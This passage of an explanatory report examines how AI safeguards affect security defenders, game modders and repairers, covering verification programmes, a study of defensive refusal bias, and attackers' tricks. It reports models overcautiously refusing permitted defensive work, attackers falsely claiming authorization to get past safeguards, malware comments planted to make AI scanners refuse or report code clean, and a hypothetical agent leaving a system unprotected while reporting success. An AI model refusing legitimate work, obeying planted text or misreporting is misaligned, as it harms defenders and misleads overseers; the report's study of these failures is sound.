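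The rule's posted wording doesn't mention decompilation or reverse engineering, though Parreno presented it as a crackdown on decompilation and Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Clamps Down On AI Game Clones In Strict Claude Update*, included reverse engineering among its targets. The wording would clearly cover the browser version of Masquerade, which a hobbyist had built with Claude three months earlier. It is less clear whether it covers matching decompilation, which recreates the game's program but not its art or sound. A mod is not a recreation, because it changes a game the player already has.

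The most detailed complaint came from the owner of Conflict Simulations LLC, who builds digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games. According to the developer's public report, which Constantin read, Claude kept working on these projects after the rule apparently took effect. It started refusing only when the developer asked it to check whether the rule affected the projects, and then also refused in new sessions on the same code. One commenter suggested that the project's saved notes or history now contained the refusal, which Claude would read at the start of each session. If so, the developer might have kept Claude's help by not asking about the rule.

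The developer complained that the rule could not distinguish piracy from "commissioned professional work for a game's owner". But a client who buys a boxed wargame owns only that copy, and somebody else normally owns the copyright in its art and text. Another commenter objected that such work would differ from other people's unofficial ports only if the rights holders had commissioned it. The developer also asked Anthropic to let professionals verify themselves, though Anthropic would still not know what rights each client had.

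Anthropic revised the rule within days. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban*, Addy Osmani of Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Code had been "pushing back on game projects it should have just built". If a user asks for a copy of an existing game, Claude now offers to build an original one in the same genre. That may satisfy someone who just wants a good racing game, but it doesn't help an archivist who needs a specific one.

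A rule against recreating specific games may benefit small companies as much as large ones. Koebler reports that small developers say people regularly steal their games by having AI imitate them without looking at the code. Restrictions on decompilation don't prevent this, but such a rule might.

### Four requests about game files

The rule against recreating games is mostly irrelevant to encrypted game files, and there is much less public evidence about how models handle these files. Suppose four players each tell an AI model that they own a game and need help with one of its files. Their requests may sound almost identical, but granting them would affect the publisher in quite different ways.

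The first player wants to know how the game stores its levels, perhaps to write a level editor. The answer describes the file's layout, such as which number stands for a wall. The publisher loses little, because the description contains none of the game's art and is useless without a copy of the game. Models have done this kind of work in the Masquerade project, though that is one anecdote about a very old game. If the file is encrypted, the player also has to decrypt it, and copyright law may treat that as circumvention even though the layout itself is harmless.

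The second player has changed computers and wants to recover 40 hours of saved progress. In a single-player game, the publisher loses nothing if the player does this. In an online game, someone who can read a saved file may also be able to change it, for example to add items that other players paid for. Publishers sometimes encrypt saved files to prevent this. A model can at least detect when the player's requests change from recovering a value to raising it. The published complaints about games are mostly about programs and remakes, so they provide very little evidence of whether models help with encrypted saves.

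The third player, a modder, wants to unpack the game's encrypted art. Here the file contains the copyrighted work itself. The modder may need the original only as a guide to the size and shape of a replacement, and a mod made entirely of new art contains none of the publisher's work. But unpacked art can end up on a website or in another developer's game. An intentional refusal would more likely come from the model itself or from a separate safeguard than from the cyber classifiers. There seem to be only scattered anecdotes about what models do with these requests. Some publishers permit mods or supply tools for making them, so a sensible first step for a model is to find out whether this one does.

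The fourth player wants to remove the check that stops unauthorized copies from running. If the game is still on sale, this can cost the publisher far more than one sale, because a method that works for one buyer may also work for people who never paid. But a player may have a lawful reason, such as wanting to play a game whose login server closed a year ago. Anthropic's list of cyber categories has no entry for copy protection, but it does class bypassing a login as high-risk, and a game that must contact its publisher before starting has something very like a login. A classifier might therefore block the request as an attack on a computer system, even if the player has a right to play.

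A model cannot always help a player decrypt saved games without also helping them decrypt the game's art and program code. If the publisher protects all three with the same encryption, a general tool for opening one may open the others. A player who only wanted to recover a saved game could then also copy the art and code.

Personal accounts are a particularly poor guide to how models respond to requests to remove copy protection. People who pirated a game with a model's help have good reason not to say so publicly, and people whom the model refused are unlikely to file a bug report. The lack of complaints therefore fits a model that always refuses about as well as one that often helps.

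## Security defenders and the verification programmes

Security professionals complain about blocks more openly than people who unlock games, since they can usually say whom they work for and why. Bianco (2026), of Cisco's threat research group Talos, named their complaint in *The safety penalty*. The term refers to the time defenders lose when safeguards meant for the general public get in the way of security work. For example, a model might refuse to untangle disguised malware or explain a working exploit. The analyst then has to do the job by hand, perhaps while the attacker is still inside the network.

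Like Moussouris, Bianco argues that attackers can switch to another model, and he says state-sponsored groups did so after AI companies banned them. He accepts that the penalty was once worth accepting for defenders, when hosted models reasoned much better than anything defenders could run themselves. But the newest hosted models, such as Fable, came with tighter safeguards, while open-weight models closed most of the gap in reasoning.

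Bianco wants the organization that uses an AI model, not the company that supplies it, to have the final say over what the model may do. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки*, summarizes the practical options. An organization can run a model on its own hardware, rent cloud capacity for one, or automatically send refused requests to a backup model that it controls. Organizations in the same industry could share the cost. As a much cheaper first step, Bianco suggests counting how often the current models refuse legitimate work.

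Defenders who switch to open-weight models may lose little performance when reading logs, but probably more on difficult work such as writing exploits, because these models are still less capable than the best hosted ones. Bianco's employer, Cisco, sells equipment and services to companies that might want to run their own models, so it could profit from his advice.

### Refusals during an attack

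The best first-hand account comes from Hugging Face. In July, an internal OpenAI model broke into its systems during a test for which OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose model was responsible, reports that staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. This meant submitting real attack commands and exploit code in bulk, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face concluded that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker" and moved the work to an open-weight model. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face later named the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

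Anthropic's list of cyber categories, introduced that month, classified reading logs after a break-in as benign use. Many of Fable's blocks were probably false positives by that standard.

How much harm the refusals did is less clear. Bianco says the switch delayed the response, but Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't give the length of any delay, and the company reports that AI finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Bianco also points out that Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models and that it could change models at short notice, which most organizations can't. That business also gives Hugging Face an interest in recommending such models. Still, it wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and its main advice was to have a capable model vetted and ready before an attack.

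OpenCode, a coding agent that competes with Claude Code, had a similar experience in October. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reported that 1.4% of users on OpenCode's online platform were affected. (The Hacker News is a security news site, unrelated to the forum Hacker News.) An API key is a password that lets a program use an AI service and charge the account holder. Some users soon found hundreds of dollars in charges they hadn't made.

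According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch, OpenCode co-founder Dax Raad said the attackers kept trying to get in for 48 hours. His team ran AI agents around the clock to defend its systems. The models helped for a while, then started refusing when the malicious code they had to examine set off their safeguards. Raad called this "a bit frustrating". OpenCode later got access to Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI programme for vetted defenders, and Raad said this improved the investigation. His company would benefit if programmers lost patience with Claude Code, but he also praised a rival's access scheme, which makes his account more believable. Bot Mutiny doesn't name the models that refused.

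David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science and technology advisers, cited both incidents and wrote that "the guardrails backfired". The US government may be partly responsible, because it had worked with Anthropic on the stricter Fable 5 classifier that was in place when Hugging Face was attacked. However, nobody has shown that this classifier caused the blocks.

### Why defenders need to attack

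Outside emergencies, testers complain most about models refusing to help with exploits. In InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, says it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. Attackers may have no way to reach the faulty code, or the flaw might matter only in a rare configuration. A tester therefore stages a controlled attack to see what the flaw allows and how urgently it needs fixing, then repeats the attack to check that the fix works. If a model finds flaws but won't help exploit them, the tester is left with flaws that may or may not be dangerous.

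In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes getting stuck at about this point. The engineer had asked Claude Code for easy security improvements to their own product. It found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards interrupted the work before it was finished. The engineer then used the open-weight model GLM 5.3 to prove that the problem existed, help fix it and verify the fix. The engineer doesn't appear to sell an alternative to Claude, and the work was on source code, which Anthropic says anyone may check for flaws. The post doesn't include the exact requests, so the block may have come from an attempt to demonstrate the flaw, which Anthropic restricts.

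The security writer Bruce Schneier gives a milder example in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier on Security, 2026). He writes that Fable 5 refused to edit the essay because of its topic and passed the job to a less capable model. An opinion essay is no use to an attacker, so the refusal looks like a false positive.

Some companies would use local models even if hosted ones never refused. Paolo Stagno, technical director of Crowdfense, which trades in undisclosed vulnerabilities, told reporters that his colleagues look for flaws and write exploits on their own systems to keep the material in-house. InternetUA notes that an unknown flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, or even millions. But Crowdfense mostly uses the leading hosted models for reverse engineering. Despite their complaints about the companies that provide these models, professionals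 evidently still get a good deal of help from them with binaries.

### How Anthropic checks applicants

AI companies have responded by checking the person as well as the request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone preparing a fix or an attack. When the wording doesn't show which, the company can at least check who sent the request.

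Anthropic's version, the Cyber Verification Program, began as a simple form, *Cyber Use Case*, for people who thought Claude was blocking their legitimate work. It excluded organizations whose contracts stop Anthropic from keeping their data, but by July 2026 they could join through a separate workspace with data retention turned on. The programme was free, covered only Opus and Sonnet models, and had a single level of access. Approval lifted blocks on high-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, but not on prohibited uses.

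An applicant's description of their work mattered a good deal. Anthropic told an applicant at the company Fintable that it had adjusted the safeguards on the listed accounts "to allow for the cyber use cases you described" (*You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, email, 2 September 2026).

In October Anthropic divided the programme into three tiers and added its Mythos models, which it had previously kept for a small group of organizations. The table compares the tiers with the single level they replaced.

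| | Single level, July 2026 | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work permitted | Dual-use work such as exploiting vulnerabilities and building attack tools | Incident response, malware analysis, sorting and confirming reported flaws | Penetration testing, exploit development, imitating real attackers | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
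| Who may apply | Security professionals, through an account's administrator | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Limit on users | None published | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two business days | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

An application now starts in Anthropic's online portal, where the applicant chooses to verify as a business or an individual. Individuals need an original, physical passport or other government photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. A business also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work and confirm that they protect their accounts properly, for example with two-factor authentication.

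Red Team Access requires much more proof. A testing firm can qualify with an industry accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm that has neither must provide a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognized certificates, public information about its services, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past year. A company's own attack team must show that the company runs a serious security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

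Approval doesn't always take effect immediately, because on business plans and the API an administrator usually has to assign the new access to particular staff or projects. Approval also covers only the organization's own code, products and systems. A security firm that works for clients needs separate approval for each service, which is meant to take about a week. Its clients may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. As with Claude Security, Anthropic wants these clients to get results without being able to steer the model.

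Some activities remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system so nobody can use it). Requests with stated malicious intent are also forbidden, but this rule doesn't catch people who hide their intent.

Anthropic can also reject applicants whose identity is clear. It says it considers whether a government could force an organization to hand over its access, and is more cautious if the organization mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Rejected applicants may apply again after seven days.

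The new tiers look narrower than the old programme for some applicants. Exploit development now requires Red Team Access, while the old programme's single level in July could cover it for anyone Anthropic approved for that purpose. But Defense Access includes more capable models.

### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, its most capable model for security work at the time. Researchers who needed an even more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group. OpenAI still prohibited data theft, malware creation and unauthorized testing.

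A later phase of the programme added reverse engineering. VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* describes a model for vetted defenders that refuses fewer requests and will reverse-engineer binaries to analyse malware or look for vulnerabilities. Three months later, Anthropic restricted vulnerability searches in binaries for most users of Opus 5.

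By the middle of the year, OpenAI described Trusted Access as the set of rules behind Daybreak, its range of security products. It now has two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers much the same work as Anthropic's Defense Access, including malware analysis, incident response and checking fixes. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research, and can give access to specialized models such as GPT-5.6 Cyber. Individual adults can apply for Blue, but Red is for organizations.

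Applicants may have to give information about their identity, security skills, intended work and the account they will use. OpenAI also weighs their "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which favours an established security team over an individual working on one old router. It hasn't published a target time for decisions, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. After approval, users or their administrators still have to switch on the looser safeguards.

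Blue also excludes OpenAI's newest models. It reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, for example, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organization has Red. Anthropic's Defense Access includes its newest Mythos models but limits the kinds of work people may do with them. A malware analyst working alone would therefore probably do better with Anthropic. The choice is harder for someone who needs help with many ordinary tasks and can manage with an older model.

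OpenAI restricts both tiers to systems the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test, and forbids using either tier to serve outside customers. It handles data retention separately, so approval doesn't bring an exemption. Anthropic requires retention so that it can look for misuse, and this applies to everyone in its programme except organizations that already have an exemption for its most capable models. It plans to let some organizations store the data in cloud systems they control.

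### Objections from applicants

The engineer who wrote on ./techtipsy objected to handing over a passport to protect their own product, and pointed out that people can buy a knife without one. Having an identity document leaked in a data breach is also serious, and some good security researchers work under pseudonyms.

Requiring an identity document does help a company enforce its bans, because a banned user can open another account in minutes but can't easily get another passport. That benefit justifies the request better for exploit development than for a one-line fix that almost any other model could have helped with.

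Data retention worries professionals because a tester's conversations may contain a client's secrets or a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. Anthropic blocks less of what verified users do, so it needs to see their activity, but any conversation it stores could be stolen. Crowdfense avoids the problem by keeping its most sensitive work off hosted models.

Waiting for approval is worst for people who are already under attack. The attack on OpenCode lasted 48 hours, the same as Anthropic's target for deciding on Defense Access. If a company applied when such an attack started and Anthropic took the full 48 hours, approval would arrive as the attack ended. An outside firm called in to help would also need approval to work for clients.

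Security teams can avoid this by applying in advance, just as Hugging Face advises them to prepare a backup model. But small companies with no security staff are probably the least likely to do so, and may first learn of these programmes from an error message. Neither AI company's published rules describe an emergency route. Temporary approval would help these small companies at fairly modest risk if it were limited to businesses the AI company has already identified, covered only the analysis of an attack, and were followed by a full review.

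Approved users are still blocked often enough that both companies give troubleshooting advice. Sometimes the user is in the wrong account or has forgotten to switch Daybreak on. But Anthropic warns that Claude may still refuse permitted work while the company refines its safeguards, and OpenAI says that some safeguards can apply even with Daybreak Red. Security professionals told reporters in July that the same request could get a full answer one day, a trimmed one the next and a refusal the day after. Neither company has published how often verified users are refused, so applicants can't tell in advance whether applying is worth the effort.

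Researchers who work alone are at a further disadvantage because individuals can't apply for Red Team Access, which covers exploit development. Bug bounty hunters, whom companies pay for reporting flaws in their products, can get Defense Access, which includes confirming flaws. But as Anley argues, confirming a flaw often means writing an exploit for it, so the two kinds of work are hard to separate. Claude may therefore help an independent researcher start confirming a flaw, then refuse when the exploit begins to work.

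Limiting verification to organizations makes some sense, because an organization has a registration, colleagues who might notice misuse, and a reputation to protect. But independent researchers find many serious flaws, and an employee of a verified company can also misuse its access.

### Repairers and modders

American copyright law has separate temporary exemptions for repair, abandoned games and security research. The two AI companies have built verification programmes only for security research. Neither company mentions repairers, modders or archivists in any tier.

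A clinic that checks an abandoned program for flaws is doing security work on its own systems, so it could reasonably apply to Anthropic for Defense Access. A modder who maintains a public tool might qualify as an open-source maintainer, but Anthropic expects applicants to describe security work, and a level editor is hard to present as that. A television owner could apply as an individual researcher to look for flaws in the television's software, but an owner who only wants to remove the advertisements doesn't obviously fit either programme.

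Repair shops have an extra problem because the devices belong to their customers. Under Anthropic's rules, security work for customers needs its own approval, and fixing a washing machine that won't start isn't security work. OpenAI is less strict about ownership, since a customer could give explicit permission, but it also requires a defensive purpose and doesn't allow access on behalf of outside customers.

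This gives people a reason to describe a hobby as security research. Somebody who wants a different home screen could truthfully say they also want to know whether the television is secure, and the reviewer would struggle to tell which aim was the main one. Giving a false description would break the programme's terms, but a repairer who describes the work honestly may not be accepted.

Approval might not solve their problem anyway. Anthropic's programme loosens only its cyber safeguards, so approval would help a modder whose decompiled code looks like malware. It wouldn't change Claude Code's instruction about recreating games or a refusal that the model learned in training, and it wouldn't make breaking a copy-protection lock lawful.

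A separate scheme for owners would have to check different facts, such as whether a repair business exists and which products it services. Those checks are easier than judging an exploit developer, and a mistake would usually do less harm. But there are far more device owners than penetration testers, and few would send a passport to an AI company to fix one appliance. A classifier that recognized ordinary repair would help them more than any verification tier.

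### What an approval proves

A successful application shows that a person exists, that they probably work where they say they do, and, in the higher tiers, that others in the field recognize their skills. A company can therefore learn something about approved users as a group, but it can't use the application to check each request.

That matters because harmful requests should be rarer in this group. In the first invented example, ten in 10,000 requests were harmful, and the classifier caught nine of them while blocking about 100 harmless ones. If only one in 10,000 requests from verified users is harmful, the same classifier would still block about 100 harmless requests to catch at most one harmful request. A company therefore has good reason to loosen the classifier for this group.

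A harmful request may do more damage when it comes from a verified user, and the risk calculation has to account for this. Verified professionals know better than most people how to use an exploit, and the model gives their accounts more help. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* concedes that the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

Vetting an account's owner doesn't help if someone else is using the account. The OpenCode thieves ran up charges on other people's keys without being vetted themselves. If a stolen key belonged to an organization with looser safeguards, the thief could get those too. To address this risk, Anthropic currently requires keys used with Defense Access to expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 the programme won't accept API keys at all.

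Permission for a particular job is harder to confirm. A company's attack team confirms in its application that someone will authorize each test, but the model doesn't see that authorization when the test begins. A tester with a clean record might upload a Samsung television's software under a contract with Samsung, out of curiosity about a set at home, or by mistake after the contract has ended. The file and the account's verification would be the same in all three cases.

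## Claimed purposes and alarming words

Most people who ask an AI model for help with a binary have no verified account, so they can only explain who they are and why they need the help. In a study of student defenders, models refused more often when the students explained themselves, the opposite of what an honest person would expect.

### Student defenders under attack

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers. Each exchange consists of one request and one answer from one of three 2024 models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3. The researchers treat every refusal as a mistake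 because the students had permission to defend their systems.

Overall, the models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The models most often refused requests about system hardening (changing a computer's settings to make it harder to attack), at 43.8%. They refused 34.3% of requests about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment and 18.9% about incident response, but none about reading logs.

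The researchers sorted the requests by keyword, and the malware category included any request that mentioned reverse engineering or decompiling. That category's rate is the study's closest figure for reverse engineering, though many of the requests in it were probably about actual malware.

They also compared requests by wording, searching for 11 terms common in attacks, such as "exploit" and "payload", and for signs of authorization, such as a mention of the competition. Then they had a language model rewrite requests to remove the authorization. The group sizes in the table are estimated from the published percentages.

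| Requests | Approximate number | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| With an attack term | 120 | 30.5% |
| Without an attack term | 2,270 | 11.2% |
| With a sign of authorization | 110 to 140 | 21.8% |
| The same tasks, rewritten without it | 110 to 140 | 13.7% |
| Without a sign of authorization | 2,250 to 2,280 | 11.6% |
| With both an attack term and a sign of authorization | 10 | 50.0% |

Models refused requests that mentioned authorization almost twice as often as requests that didn't. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may mark the request as sensitive, or that a model trained on examples of attackers' tricks may treat a claim of authority as one of them. The 50% figure represents only about five refusals out of ten requests.

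Campbell (2026) adds, in a summary of the study in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, that models seemed somewhat more willing to help when a student described an attack already under way. Campbell gives no figure for this and says the benefit disappeared when the request contained attack terms or a claim of authorization.

### How reliable the comparison is

A third possible reason for the extra refusals is that students mentioned their authorization mainly when they wanted something that sounded bad, since few people would explain their authority before asking how to read a log. The rewritten requests should rule this out because they keep the task the same. Refusals did fall, but only by about ten.

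The paper also describes this test confusingly. It says the researchers rewrote refused requests, but if they had used only those, the starting refusal rate would have been 100%, not 21.8%. Which requests they used matters because a model can answer a request it refused the first time, even if the wording hasn't changed. The researchers report no second run with unchanged requests, which would have shown how often that happens. The one rewritten request they publish still mentions a contest of sorts.

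The study's list of authorization signs is loose too. It includes "pentest", short for penetration test, which is an offensive job, and "defender", which is part of the name of Microsoft's antivirus program. Some of the requests in this group may therefore have claimed no authority. The study is decent evidence that mentioning authorization didn't help the students, and weaker evidence that it hurt them.

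The comparison of attack terms has a similar problem. The paper calls requests with and without these terms "semantically equivalent", but it seems to compare different requests, not two versions of the same one. A request that contains "exploit" is often for a riskier task.

The researchers' method of counting refusals may exaggerate this effect. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained phrases typical of refusals, including warnings that something is potentially malicious or could be misused. A helpful explanation of a suspicious file might contain such a warning, so this method probably inflated the refusal rate for malware analysis in particular.

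Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and found refusals in 35% of them, while the program had found refusals in 50%. They conclude that their published rates are upper limits. That doesn't quite follow, because the program flagged only 12.2% of the full data, so the 200 answers must have contained unusually many refusals. The published figures imply that the program wrongly flagged about 35 of the 200 answers and missed about five refusals. Unflagged answers are far more common in the full data. If the program mislabeled the same shares of flagged and unflagged answers there, the missed refusals would roughly cancel out the wrong flags, and the overall rate could be about right even if many individual labels are wrong.

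Attack terms also account for few of the refusals, since the percentages imply that about seven in eight refused requests contained none of the 11 terms. The researchers tested how well different features predict a refusal, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Attack terms and signs of authorization together scored 0.572, while an embedding, a list of numbers representing the meaning of the whole request, scored 0.827. So the models were probably not just reacting to particular words, although Campbell describes them as relying heavily on surface wording. The researchers suggest that the models refuse requests whose meaning is close to something harmful, but acknowledge that they haven't established what the models learned to avoid.

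It is unclear how much of this applies to current models. The researchers looked for refusals in the text of the answers, so they measured refusals that models learned in training. On today's Claude models, however, classifiers probably cause most of the blocks.

Campbell and colleagues wanted safety tests to count wrong refusals as well as harmful answers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that counts both, using four public tests and one of the company's own. Measuring the effect of a stated purpose would also require pairs of requests that are identical except for that statement.

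### False claims by attackers

Models have some reason to doubt such claims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had posed as entrants in security competitions to get help from Google's Gemini. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published the same month, reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had posed as security testers when using Claude.

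Such lies seem to work often. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes records of AI conversations that Cisco's Talos group collected from attackers' computers. Most attackers used no sophisticated methods, and models usually complied when the attackers said they had permission. One attacker whose model refused switched to an uncensored model, which finished the task.

This can be consistent with the student data, even though the two seem to conflict. The three models still answered about 78% of the requests that mentioned authorization, so a claim can make refusal more likely even if most requests that include one get a helpful answer. The Talos records also don't show that the claims changed the outcome, because nobody sent the same requests without them. And an attacker who gets a refusal usually has more time to try again than a student whose server is under attack.

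### Text planted to stop AI analysts

Malware analysts have a further problem, because the malware's author can write part of what the model reads. Comments in source code don't affect how the program runs, but an AI model reads them along with the code.

*GuardBreaker*, by the security company ESET, describes a malicious script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned hacking group, used against a target in Ukraine. In a comment in the script, the group had planted an unrelated request of a kind that AI models are known to refuse. ESET believes the group wanted an AI scanner to stop reading before it reached the malicious code. The discovery shows that the group tried this, but not that it worked on any scanner.

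According to ESET, the security company Socket found that other attackers had also put text meant to trigger AI companies' policies in malicious code packages that programmers download. Another company, StepSecurity, examined the same broader campaign and found instructions for AI models to report a package as clean.

Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, reports that Talos collected 84 malware samples containing text aimed at AI analysts, dating from January 2025 to July 2026. The best techniques changed the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That figure covers false reassurances as well as attempts to cause a refusal, and ordinary techniques presumably work less often. But planting the text takes almost no effort. Talos found one early comment copied word for word into nine other scripts by at least four attackers.

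The damage depends on what happens after a refusal. If a company's scanner treats a file it couldn't analyse as harmless, attackers can choose which files it skips. If it sends the file to a person instead, the attacker only delays the analysis. Juraj Janosik, who heads ESET's AI work, told Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, that AI analysis needs to be backed up by other methods, such as running a file in isolation to see what it does. He thinks some of these are cheaper and more reliable than AI. ESET sells such methods, but the advice seems sound because they still work when a model refuses to read a file.

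Fetterman recommends building AI tools to treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as instructions. Planted text can also help defenders identify malware. They can search for it because it has to be readable to work, and an innocent program has little reason to address an AI analyst.

Decoy comments are harder for a classifier to handle than for the main model, which can recognize the decoy and carry on. A classifier that screens for dangerous subjects may flag the comment because it does mention one. Anthropic's classifiers also check files, so an analyst could lose access to the better model because of a sentence an attacker wrote.

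### Refusals as clues to flaws

A refusal can also reveal information. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* describes what the security company calls Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery, in which safeguards meant to keep models from helping attackers can point to problems that defenders can interpret and act on. If a model discusses most of a program freely but refuses to discuss one part, the program's developer has a reason to look at that part more closely.

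Refusals can save someone a lot of work in finding a program's flaws, even if many of the refusals are mistaken. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, five of which contain a serious flaw. A safeguard blocks discussion of four of the five and, by mistake, of 20 harmless functions. Someone who inspects only those 24 functions will find four of the five flaws. If the safeguard blocks 200 harmless functions instead, they have to inspect 204 to find the same four, so a wider safety margin hides the flaws better.

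The clue doesn't help defenders who don't notice it, and an attacker with the same program can look for it too. A bare refusal may even help an attacker more than a defender, because the attacker needs only one flaw, while the defender also has to understand and fix it. The planted comments make the clue even less reliable, since a model may stop because of what somebody wrote about the code rather than the code itself.

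### Whether to believe a stated purpose

A model must consider stated purposes to serve honest users, but if it believes them, anyone who lies can fool it. Google Threat Intelligence Group says the attackers' questions would have been benign coming from a real competition entrant. Google then strengthened its classifiers and the model itself to refuse such help, so real entrants may now get more refusals. The students at the defence competition were much the kind of people the attackers had pretended to be.

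Even if attackers claim authorization more often than honest users do, most of the people who claim it may be honest. In another invented example, ten of 10,000 requests are harmful. Six of the ten attackers claim authorization, and so do 1,998 of the 9,990 honest users, or one in five. The claim triples the chance that a request is harmful, from 0.1% to 0.3%, so a model would be right to treat it as slightly suspicious. But if the model refused everyone who made the claim, it would turn away 333 honest users for each attacker.

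Trusting the claim separates honest users from attackers only until the attackers learn that it works. Anyone can make the claim, so all ten attackers will then make it and get whatever help it brings.

#### Checking the claim against the conversation

A model can compare what people say about themselves with everything else they send. If someone claims to be repairing their own television but uploads a list of a hospital's user accounts, the claim doesn't fit the file. This comparison catches careless liars, but careful ones will supply details that match, and an honest person in a hurry may supply none. The students' exchanges each contained only one request, so the models had no earlier messages to compare it with.

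Behaviour over a longer period is harder to fake. In the espionage case, the attackers' story held up at first, but Anthropic says the sustained attack eventually triggered detection. However, the campaign had about 30 targets, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Monitoring over time therefore works better for stopping a long campaign than for deciding whether to answer the first question.

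#### Weighing the harm of a lie

A model's response could also depend on how much harm would follow if the claim were false. If a liar could do little harm with the answer, the claim hardly matters and the model can help everyone. If the answer could do great damage, an unsupported claim shouldn't be enough to get it. The claim then matters only for requests between these extremes.

Some of the refusals in the student data look hard to defend by this standard. Someone who lies about being a defender and gets advice on system hardening will mostly end up with a more secure computer, and explaining malware mainly helps its victims. The students' honesty mattered less in these cases than the models' refusal rates suggest.

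For the requests in between, the decision depends on how many people lie, how much harm they could do, and how much honest users benefit. If one in 100 people who make a certain claim is lying, helping all of them is worthwhile as long as the harm from the one liar is less than 99 times the benefit to an honest user. But a model can only estimate these numbers roughly, and the share of liars will rise if the claim is known to work. Harm is hard to estimate because a method for getting past a login is nearly harmless on an abandoned game but could be disastrous at a hospital, and the request may not show which one the code came from.

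#### Getting proof from outside

Campbell wants AI systems to treat authorization as "a first-class system signal, not just text in a prompt", so that it comes from a source the user can't alter. Existing verification programmes partly do this by confirming who someone is, but a signal could also specify the job they are authorized to do. For example, the organizers of a student competition could register the teams' accounts and the computers they are defending, and their permission could expire when the contest ends. The permission would not cover a student's request for help with a bank's computers.

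Such a signal would be particularly useful for AI agents that work without supervision. A company that sets up a security agent would normally describe the agent's job and authority in its standing instructions. Campbell and colleagues warn that this description might itself make refusals more likely, although they didn't test any agents. A student who gets a refusal can rephrase the request or do the job by hand, but an agent might instead leave a computer unprotected and report that the work is finished.

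Outside proof works only if somebody can provide it. An employer can confirm a tester's contract and a competition can confirm its entrants, but the owner of a second-hand television has nobody to vouch for them. Demanding proof from every owner would mostly exclude honest people with small problems. Because a lie in such requests would do little harm, a model could answer them without proof, and it would at least have no reason to treat an honest explanation as a warning sign.

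## OpenAI's move from refusing requests to limiting answers

Earlier training had mainly taught models when to refuse. In August 2025 OpenAI described a way to train models to give the harmless part of an answer when the whole answer could be dangerous. This could help people who cannot prove what they own or intend, because some help is safe whoever receives it.

### How a model learns to refuse

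A language model starts out predicting text, with no particular habit of refusing. El Touny explains that developers then train it in two steps. First, they show it requests paired with ideal answers, which for harmful requests are refusals. Then people or other models compare possible answers to the same request, and the training adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. A signal called a reward drives this adjustment.

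Refusal training rewards a model for declining requests that its developers consider harmful and for helping with the rest. The model therefore learns to sort requests, and what someone could do with an answer matters only through how the developers label the request.

This can let a model learn shortcuts. For example, if developers want it to refuse 95 of 100 training requests that mention breaking encryption, a model that refuses all 100 is right 95 times without learning what makes the other five harmless. It may later refuse to help someone who is locked out of their own backup. It may also answer a dangerous request that lacks the usual warning signs.

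Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, sent OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. The model refused the request that sounded slightly more suspicious and answered the other in full. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason about its written safety policy before answering, but that didn't help here. In its reasoning, o3 treated the request it refused as one for weapon instructions and the other as a technical calculation.

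### Tests of exaggerated refusal

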